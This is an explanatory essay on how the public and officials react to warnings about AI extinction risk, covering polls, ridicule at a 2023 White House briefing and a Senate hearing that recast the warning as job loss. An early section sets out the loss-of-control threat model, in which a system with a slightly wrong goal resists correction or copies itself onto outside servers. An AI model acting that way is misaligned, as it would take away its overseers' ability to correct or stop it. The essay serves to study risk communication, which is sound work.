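# Ridicule, denial and job worries in response to AI risk, and what they mean for risk communication

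## What the warnings say and how public reactions are measured

Since 2023, many AI researchers, several heads of AI companies and some campaign groups have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and, in the worst case, end humanity. Some people laughed, some refused to believe it, some disagreed and gave reasons, and some responded as if the warning were about unemployment. Opinion has also moved. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Campaigners, psychologists and pollsters have tried to explain these responses, and their explanations matter to anyone who has to decide how to talk about the risk. To judge the explanations, readers need to understand the warning itself and what a poll can and cannot measure.

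### The warning

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but either can exist without the other. A group that used AI to design a pathogen might threaten everyone's survival even if the AI followed every instruction. An AI agent that copied itself onto outside servers and kept running for a week would be out of control without endangering humanity. Most of the warnings are about loss of control leading to extinction.

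The argument is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed. Developers train such a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and they cannot yet check with confidence what goals it has learned. Greater intelligence would not by itself fix a bad goal because, according to what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, a system's capability and its goals can vary independently. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids having the goal changed, so one with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. If it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, it might well prevent them from doing so, and they might not get a second attempt.

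An AI researcher's essay, *Facing AI extinction* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion by analogy. Humans outcompeted other species for resources because of their cognitive abilities, and many of those species died out. AI could deprive humans of resources in the same way. More concretely, it could displace them from the economy and then, through manipulation, from politics. The essay answers the objection that people would still control AI by pointing to their incentives, arguing that many might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping.

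Critics dispute each step. Some doubt that trained systems will have anything like stable goals. Others expect engineers to find and fix faults as they appear, as they have with aircraft, or point out that people can design and test AI systems, which no animal could do with its human competitors. A person who disagrees with the warning for reasons like these is not in denial about it.

Job loss is a different sort of problem from loss of control. It belongs among the present harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or that people widely expect soon, such as bias, disinformation, harm to children and unemployment. When a firm replaces its clerks with software, the software works and the employer stays in charge. The damage falls on only some people, and a government can compensate them or change course later. Under loss of control, the software does not do what its owner wants, the owner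 is in danger along with everyone else, and there may be no chance to change course afterward. Economic displacement is still a step in the essay's argument, because people who no longer do the work have less bargaining power. Someone who answers a warning about AI with a remark about jobs may therefore be changing the subject, or may be raising an early step in that argument.

### Frames, and three ways of not answering

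A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and what the remedy would be. Suppose an AI company announces that software now does the work of half its research staff. In an employment frame, the problem is lost income, the responsible parties are employers and legislators, and the remedy is retraining or wage insurance. In a loss-of-control frame, the problem is that AI systems are helping to design their own successors while fewer people check the results. The responsible parties are the company and its regulator, and the remedy is outside testing or perhaps a halt. Both frames are consistent with the announcement, but the remedies in each leave the other problem unsolved.

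Job-market reframing means responding to a warning about extinction or loss of control as if it were about jobs. It differs from derision, which treats the warning or the person giving it as laughable, and from denial, which rejects a fact, its meaning or its practical consequences for reasons other than the evidence. Someone who has thought about the risk and decided that other problems deserve more effort is doing none of these.

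The belief that such reactions are typical comes largely from people who have met with them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, states this belief most fully in its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. In the opening line, the group writes that most people first react with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief" and feel fear only after long thought. The page is undated but refers to May 2023 as very recent, so it mostly reflects experience from the first months after AI risk reached a wide public.

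PauseAI suggests many reasons why people dismiss warnings about AI. Laughter makes others less willing to speak. Normalcy bias, the tendency to expect life to go on as usual, delays people's response to real disasters; PauseAI's page cites office workers who shut down their computers before leaving the World Trade Center in 2001. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, pushes listeners towards easier explanations, such as that the scientists are a cult or that the companies want publicity. People have heard failed prophecies of the end of the world but have never seen it happen. They also avoid thinking about their own deaths.

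All this is plausible, but none of it is based on measurement, since PauseAI counted no reactions and compared no groups. PauseAI also treats the danger as established and asks why people fail to see it, which leaves little room for people who have heard the case and found it weak. Other insider accounts are more careful on this point. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a post on a forum where many insiders write, acknowledges that there are rational arguments against the risk but does not cover them. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, and Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with AI safety staff, warn that their own pessimism makes them more likely to notice coping mechanisms and wishful thinking in others.

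The better evidence on PauseAI's page is people's testimony about themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, explains that he had not wanted to think much about the danger, because it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's work might threaten humanity. Jeff Clune, another AI researcher, recalls that admitting to worry was "almost dangerous from a career perspective". *Facing AI extinction* likewise describes researchers who were too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction. These accounts make motivated dismissal among AI researchers fairly credible, but they are much weaker evidence about everybody else.

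PauseAI's list does not include job-market reframing. The evidence for it comes from individual exchanges, the best known of which took place at a Senate hearing in 2023.

### Four things a poll can measure

Polls about these reactions seem to contradict one another. Large majorities say AI worries them, but hardly anyone names it as a leading problem. Much of the contradiction goes away once one distinguishes whether people say they are worried when asked, whether they bring up AI unprompted, how likely they think the harms are, and whether they are willing to act.

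Prompted concern is the share of people who say they are worried when a survey names the risk. It tends to run high because saying yes is easy and doesn't rule out any other answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to give priority to protecting the workforce, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

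Salience is how highly people rank an issue among all the problems they care about, especially without prompting. The strictest test is an open question. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% gave an answer in the category of advancing computers and technology, although respondents could name several problems. This probably understates AI's salience slightly, since a driver who fears that AI will take his job may say "jobs". Giving respondents a list of issues is a less strict test. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other.

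Surveys can separately ask how likely people think a catastrophe is. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. That may be right, but some respondents may have used "likely" loosely, and others may believe in the danger but see nothing their vote could do about it. The results are about equally consistent with denial, resignation and careless survey answers.

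Polls that ask people to compare risks give different results from polls that ask about one risk alone. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that in nine Western countries in August 2025, only 9–16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. In the American figures, published in *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, AI was at 16%, behind an asteroid at 22%. These results don't refute Jain's 27%, because someone can think AI is likely to cause extinction but that three other causes are more likely, and the two polls were about nine months apart.

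Experts' answers also depend on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers, answering in their own words, were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The article presents this as a corrective to media hype. The result shows which worry comes first to researchers' minds, and the other 97% may have held any view on how likely extinction is.

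Campaigners want people to be willing to act, but this is the hardest reaction to measure, because promising to sign a petition is easier than signing one. One substitute is to measure what people search for online. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, examined Google searches and found that interest in "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the public warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. They concede that search data are volatile, and that donations or membership of campaign groups would be a more reliable measure.

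### The Seismic survey of June 2025

One survey shows that these quantities can differ widely. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public engagement with AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), led by comparing the roughly 60% who were concerned about AI replacing human relationships with the 57% who were concerned about AI causing mass unemployment.

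Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, and their co-authors compare these numbers with concern about loss of control, which they put at around 60%. That figure is approximate because they attribute it to "various polls", citing Seismic's and a 2023 British government survey as examples. The three worries are within about three points of one another, so prompted concern alone doesn't show that Europeans and Americans care more about their jobs than about losing control of AI.

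The ranking of problems looks quite different, with respondents placing the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A commenter on *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a forum post about the results, noted that AI ranked as the smallest problem in the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues call this ranking unprompted, which seems too strong. In a related survey that Seismic ran in Sweden in March 2026 with the think tank Futurion, respondents rated named problems one by one (Futurion, *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt*, 2026). If the 2025 survey did the same, AI came last even though respondents were asked about it by name. The result would then be stronger evidence that AI was a low priority for the public in mid-2025, but it wouldn't measure which problems people raise by themselves.

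Part of the explanation is that people connect AI with other problems. Seismic also asked how AI would change each problem, and reported that respondents expected it to make almost everything they care about worse. In Sweden, respondents were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. On unemployment, the share expecting AI to make things worse exceeded the share expecting improvement by about 30 points among both men and women. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public sees AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure, rather than as a problem in its own right. They therefore advise campaigners to begin with harms people already feel. In a message test they ran in October 2025, jobs ranked first and extinction last.

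The survey assessed readiness to act separately. Respondents placed themselves between opposing statements on fifteen questions, and a statistical model sorted them into twenty groups. Seismic then selected five groups that were more civically active and either more concerned about AI or in jobs more exposed to it. One of these, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI eagerly and is twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost all of their work. Another, the "World Guardians", feels fairly safe at work but worries about future generations, climate change and AI decisions in war. People who act therefore seem to be motivated by more than their personal exposure to AI.

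The focus groups suggest that respondents may mean different things by control. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the Urbanites see AI's arrival in the economy as part of a wider story of loss of control, but the remarks they quote concern exploited labour and rich technologists who care only about money. Those speakers fear that other people will control AI at their expense, whereas researchers who warn of loss of control fear that nobody will control it. A survey question that doesn't distinguish between these fears will count both, so some of the 60% may be worried about control by other people.

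Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) drew on a survey from the same month as Seismic's. According to New Space Economy (2025), 57% of the public rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%). Loss of human control was mentioned by 17%, about twice the 9% who mentioned job loss. These answers are some evidence against the view that the public hears every warning about AI as a warning about work.

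People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than about its effect on their own. In the nine countries that YouGov surveyed, the most common view (45–66%) was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, yet 67–80% of people in work were not worried about its effect on their current job. Warnings about jobs therefore also suffer from seeming remote from daily life, which campaigners often treat as a problem specific to warnings about extinction.

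### Beyond the United States and Europe

All five countries in Seismic's study are fairly rich democracies, and Trippenbach and colleagues caution that attitudes elsewhere may differ substantially. They do differ, but not simply between Western countries and the rest. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025, and reports the answers of Generation Z, the youngest adults. The share who called the dangers of AI "very serious" was 40% in both India and the United States, 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, and 34% in Kenya. It was 18% in France and Sweden, 13% in China and Italy, and 12% in Japan.

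A second survey from 2025 also has the United States at the top, but it ranks Italy high and India low, the reverse of the first survey. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), about half of Americans were more concerned than excited and only Italy matched that share, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

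Age may explain some of this, because GlobeScan's figures cover only young people. Its samples average under a thousand people per market, of whom Generation Z is only a fraction, and an online survey in India or Kenya misses everyone without internet access. The two organizations also ask different questions. Pew asks people to weigh worry against hope, while GlobeScan asks only about danger, so an Indian student who expects great things of AI but thinks it very dangerous would look relaxed in Pew's survey and alarmed in GlobeScan's.

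A poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First offers some support for that reading. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that respondents in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, and those in the United States and Canada the least. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Seismic's respondents had ranked AI far lower a year earlier, but they were asked about problems today. Job displacement and loss of human control were among the most common fears, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

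## Laughter at a White House briefing in March 2023

Most of the surveys above date from 2025 and 2026, but campaigners' belief that people laugh at warnings about AI goes back to the spring of 2023. At a briefing on March 30, for which there is an official transcript, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

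### What the letter and the article asked for

Two documents lay behind the question. One was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to force them to stop if they did not do so quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause was not a ban on all AI research. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by May 5 there were 27,565. The letter's short list of questions includes one about automating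 away all the jobs and another about losing control of civilization, so a reader could take it as a warning about either.

The other document was an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like current conditions, everyone would most likely die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and a limit on computing power that would fall over the years. He said countries that agreed to this should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

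The article had a mixed reception. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to nuke countries that kept developing it. He replied that he had meant accepting a risk of nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. A newspaper column, BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), presented the article's argument without mockery. The aliens in its headline match Yudkowsky's image, in the article, of an alien civilization thinking at millions of times human speed.

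### The exchange

Most of the briefing was sombre. Russia had just detained Evan Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on espionage charges, and a gunman had killed three children at a Nashville school earlier that week. According to the White House transcript, the mood lightened just before AI came up, when a reporter asked whether President Biden would attend a baseball game that season. The reporter said it was "not a life-or-death question", and Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, laughed and agreed.

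Peter Doocy of Fox News spoke next. He said a thousand of the world's smartest people were warning that AI posed profound risks to society and humanity, and that they wanted the government to regulate it. He asked whether it would. The transcript shows no laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

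Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". He tried again, saying, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that there was a comprehensive process, and said that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns. He asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She replied that the administration was taking this very seriously, then mentioned the "very dramatic way" in which he had described the risks, and people laughed again. They laughed a third time when Doocy asked if there was anything more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and a fourth when she agreed that it was "pretty dramatic".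 She thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter, returning to Gershkovich, began, "Sorry, a little more serious topic."

Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times. This is weak evidence of her view of AI, because she also had nothing to share that afternoon about energy trade with Mexico or a presidential visit to Nashville. Instead of answering, she pointed to the Blueprint. Fox News listed its five principles as safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The first might extend further, but the other four deal with present harms. She also replied about the letter, although Doocy had quoted the article. She therefore answered a warning about extinction by talking about present harms, quite possibly because that was the text she had ready.

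The next reporter's apology suggests that the reporter had taken the exchange about AI as comic relief. It was probably not as bad as it reads, though it seems to treat the death of everyone as less serious than one man's arrest. The man was a colleague of the people in the room and had been in the news for only hours, and anyone turning from a round of jokes to a friend's imprisonment would say something similar.

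### Why people might have laughed

More than fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had written about one possible cause of such laughter, which he called the absurdity heuristic. People judge a claim unlikely when it conflicts with their sense of what normally happens. This usually works, for example when someone says that a little blue man will catch him if he jumps off a cliff. Yudkowsky thought it failed when people had better information than surface appearances, as with a helium balloon, which rises although most objects fall. He thought it also failed over long periods, because what counts as normal changes. In 1913, American prosecutors called it absurd that Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer, expected to send a human voice across the Atlantic within a few years.

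Yudkowsky went further and argued that calling predictions about the future "absurd" had worked less well than saying "I don't know". That seems too strong, because his examples are absurd-sounding things that happened, and nobody keeps a list of the far larger number that didn't. The later essay *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* makes the more modest argument that the mistake is to stop thinking about an idea because it seems ridiculous, as some people do with evolution.

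The transcript fits this explanation fairly well. People laughed at "literally everyone on Earth will die" but not at "profound risks to society and humanity", although both described dangers of AI. Doocy himself said that the prediction sounded crazy and asked whether it was, but nobody addressed the question. His wording had also made the claim stranger. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die if somebody built an AI far smarter than people. In Doocy's version, everyone would die unless "AI development" paused, which would have been harder to believe for a listener whose idea of AI was ChatGPT, then four months old.

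The warning's likeness to science fiction is another possible explanation for the laughter, but it better explains how reporters retold the warning. Doocy's question about self-awareness was the most film-like moment of the exchange, and it drew no laugh of its own. Journalists supplied most of the likeness. Self-awareness is a staple of films about rebellious machines, but Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on whether AI was conscious. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, told readers of the Independent that the question was about robots, which nobody in the exchange had mentioned. Film references still came up in focus groups in 2026.

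It is also unclear whether associating AI with films makes people more or less likely to believe warnings about it. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, blames films for making people too ready to believe such warnings. He argues that nuclear weapons inspired decades of stories, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Godzilla*, in which uncontrolled science endangers humanity, and that people now see AI through them. If he is right, these films make the danger easier to imagine, even though they also make warnings about it easy to laugh at.

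Lewis argues mainly from the record of failed predictions. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine. Writers in the early 1970s thought four billion people were more than the planet could sustain, and it now has eight billion. Peak oil, the expected permanent decline in oil production, did not arrive on schedule either. A person who has heard many confident prophecies of doom, all of them wrong, has good reason to start by assigning the next one a low probability.

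Lewis's examples don't support his confidence when he writes that the question is not whether those who warn about AI are right, "since they are not". He also counts a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, against seven million deaths from Covid-19. But seven million is the official count, and the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone is about twice that, so the forecast was not far off. He accepts that nuclear war was a genuine existential risk although it never happened, so a catastrophe that fails to occur does not prove that the people who warned of it were foolish. The record could hardly include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be around to note it. Nothing in the transcript suggests that people in the room were thinking of earlier prophecies, though many of them must have covered a few.

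The remaining explanation for the laughter, Doocy's delivery, fits the transcript best. All four laughs came right after an understatement or a remark about drama, and nobody laughed when he asked plainly whether the claim was crazy. Reading out a prediction that everyone would die and then asking whether it "does not sound good" has the structure of a joke, and it came moments after a cheerful exchange about baseball. Jean-Pierre also responded first to his delivery.

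Still, a joke like that works only on some subjects. If Doocy had described Gershkovich's likely sentence and asked whether it sounded good, the room would have been silent. People could laugh about extinction because it seemed so distant or unlikely that the joke hurt nobody present. The delivery explains the timing of the laughter, but one or more of the other causes must explain why people felt free to laugh. Some may also have laughed because the idea frightened them, which would be a kind of denial, but a transcript can't show whether they did.

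### How laughter spreads and silences

People in groups look to one another to decide whether something is serious. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when each person privately has doubts, sees that everyone else seems calm, and concludes that the others know there is nothing to worry about. Because the others are doing the same, a whole room of people can act as if they believe something that few of them do.

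The standard demonstration is a 1968 study by two American psychologists, Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters then let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror while the room filled. Some students sat alone, some in groups of three, and some with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke. 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those with the actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three ordinary students, even though it became thick enough to make people cough.

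If the three students in each ordinary group had acted as people did when alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. At least one person should have spoken up in about 98% of these groups, but someone did in only 38%. The samples were small, with only eight groups of three, but chance alone would hardly produce so large a gap.

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people think they hesitate because they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. He expected no such signal for AI. Evidence would pile up, but each piece would be open to argument, and worry would never become respectable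 all at once.

Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, doubts much of this. She points out that Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, in which people who see others relaxed fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous in the first place. She also found that alarms do not reliably get people to leave. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while a fire alarm rang. She thinks embarrassment slows the growth of concern but doesn't stop it. As evidence accumulates, a few people accept looking silly, which makes it easier for others to follow. The rise in concern about AI between 2023 and 2026 fits her account better than one in which people stay paralysed.

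The best way to warn people depends on which explanation is right. If listeners understand the danger but are embarrassed to say so, a long list of respected signatories should help, and the pause letter was an attempt to provide one. If they see that their neighbours are calm and sincerely conclude that nothing is wrong, they need clearer evidence, and more signatures will help only to the extent that people treat them as evidence.

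The smoke experiment also has limits. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of real public fights in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were around. But a fight is easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke from a vent, which could be steam. Warnings about future AI are more like the smoke, because they concern something nobody has seen and experts disagree about what the signs mean.

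EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists "audience inhibition", the reluctance to act in front of others, among the reasons why bystanders hold back, and a televised briefing has a large and unforgiving audience. The people in the room also laughed, which signals more actively than staying calm that a remark is not serious, and the most powerful person present had joined in. A reporter who privately thought the warning deserved a follow-up would have had to ask it just after Jean-Pierre had thanked Doocy for the drama. No one asked one, and the remaining questions covered a Tesla factory, Russian grain and the debt ceiling, among other things. The laughter may have silenced reporters, but the same thing could happen at an ordinary briefing, where most of them arrive with questions their editors want answered.

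### The reputation trap and the low bar

Ridicule can do more lasting damage to a field of research. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described a "reputation trap" around cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature. Scientists who take such a subject seriously lose standing, so reputable scientists avoid it. Their absence can then keep the subject disreputable whether or not the claim is true.

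There is some evidence of a trap of this kind around AI risk. Jeff Clune recalled that admitting to worry was almost dangerous for his career, and Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that more researchers expected a catastrophe than dared to say so in public. By March 2023, though, the trap was already weakening, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had both signed the letter. The idea also needs careful handling, because any crank can claim to be caught in such a trap, and ridicule of a theory is not evidence for it.

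*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that whether a ridiculous-sounding claim is worth looking into depends on what would happen if it were true. The worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way when they treat many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart attacks, because sending home one real case is much worse than examining a healthy patient.

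The expected number of deaths from a possible disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the Space Shuttle had roughly a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophic failure on each launch, which for a crew of seven means 0.07 expected deaths. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means 800. Price bases the 1 in 10 million figure on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, and offers it as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is loose, because flights are repeated events and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for AI. The limit would be very different if it applied to each training run than if it applied to a century of development.

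Price's main example is the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of its booster rockets, warned the day before that rubber seals could fail in the cold. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers gave in, the seals failed, and seven people died. Price concludes that disrespect for someone who brings an unwelcome message is itself a danger sign. The case has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's examples, because people forget the engineers whose fears came to nothing. But it does show that the manager's sarcasm had little to do with whether the seals were safe.

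The obvious objection to a bar this low is that almost any imagined danger would meet it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to kill a trillion trillion people. You don't believe him, but if you multiply even a minute probability by a large enough number, you ought to hand over the wallet. Anyone could stop any project in the same way by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that we have to rely on experts to judge which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities they give for AI are very far from tiny.

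The reply works against the example of the stranger with magical powers, but it depends on the experts' estimates, and a critic who thinks those are guesswork won't accept that they meet any threshold. The argument also supports some responses much better than others. Inquiry takes little effort, so a low threshold for it is easy to defend, and by that standard "It sounds crazy. But is it?" was a good question that deserved an answer. A six-month pause has greater downsides. Airstrikes on data centres could start a nuclear war, so a mistake in either direction might be catastrophic, and the asymmetry Price relies on largely disappears.

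### How asteroids stopped being funny

Scientists who study asteroid impacts say that their subject had a "giggle factor" until the 1990s. The danger resembled AI risk in that it was global, had no precedent in recorded history, and sounded like the plot of a film.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare on Earth's surface but common in asteroids. In 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres wide passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers spotted it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study the risk of impacts, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes to search for large asteroids. Around the same time, geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico as the likely site of the impact that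 killed the dinosaurs.

In July 1994, more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision over a year in advance, so telescopes around the world were watching. The impacts left dark scars, some as large as Earth. Researchers generally credit this event with ending the giggles. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years.

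The comet was much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, since everyone saw it and knew that others had seen it. But it came after fourteen years of accumulating evidence, as Grace would expect, and the proposed remedy, telescopes, cost little and threatened no industry. The comet hit Jupiter in full view and hurt nobody, but there is nowhere an AI disaster could do the same. Lesser AI incidents might serve as warnings instead, but people can argue over what they mean, whereas nobody could dispute that a comet had hit a planet. Astronomers could also estimate from craters how often impacts occur, and there is no comparable record for the loss of control over an AI more capable than people.

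### From the briefing room to the public

The White House briefing room has 49 seats, and the people in them are mostly political reporters. The transcript doesn't show how many of them laughed, and Asher mentions only "several other people" besides Jean-Pierre. If pluralistic ignorance was at work, the laughter is a poor guide to what even those people believed, and a much poorer guide to what Americans outside the room believed. It is better evidence of what was socially acceptable in March 2023, when a government spokeswoman could laugh on camera at a warning of human extinction and expect the room to laugh with her.

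The Independent put Jean-Pierre's laugh in its headline about the exchange, while Fox News, whose reporter had drawn the laughter, published a sober policy story that quoted the TIME article at length and described a growing debate among Americans and lawmakers. Fox News asked the National Security Council for the administration's position and had received no comment after more than 24 hours. On October 30, 2023, seven months after the briefing, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies developing the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government.

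## The 2023 Senate hearing that turned extinction into job loss

On May 16, 2023, just under seven weeks after the White House briefing, a US senator read a warning about human extinction to the man who had written it and suggested that it might have been about jobs. Nobody laughed during the exchange, which is the best-known case of job-market reframing and is recorded in a transcript.

### The exchange

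The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded that the chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks by ChatGPT. He then spoke himself about disinformation, housing discrimination, fraud and deepfakes. "Perhaps the biggest nightmare", he said, was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers, who might need training and relocation.

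When Blumenthal questioned Altman, he returned to "the jobs issue". He quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare in the long term. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

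Altman answered only the second question. He expected a significant effect on jobs but thought it hard to predict. He said that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He also said it would entirely automate some jobs and create better ones. He did not explain the sentence that Blumenthal had quoted. Blumenthal then asked Montgomery, who checked that she was replying "on the jobs point" and described IBM's plan to train 30 million people by 2030.

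Marcus also talked about jobs at first. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would eventually replace a large fraction of jobs, perhaps in 50 years. Then he said he didn't believe employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that it would be relevant to find out.

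Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Nobody asked him what that would look like. Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped other companies would follow his example in coming forward.

Altman wrote the sentence in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), before OpenAI existed. In the next sentence he compared superhuman AI with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everybody. He then described a machine that wipes people out because they are in the way of some other goal. The post never mentions employment, so Blumenthal's reading was wrong.

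The subject got a little more attention in the rest of the hearing. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Towards the end, Marcus complained that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman thought it appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks, but asked for attention to more capable systems too. Blumenthal replied that such dangers might be closer than many people realized. Hawley then read out his own list of harms, starting with jobs and moving on to privacy, manipulation and elections, and asked whether he had missed anything. The list left out loss of control, although his next question was about the pause letter, which raises that risk.

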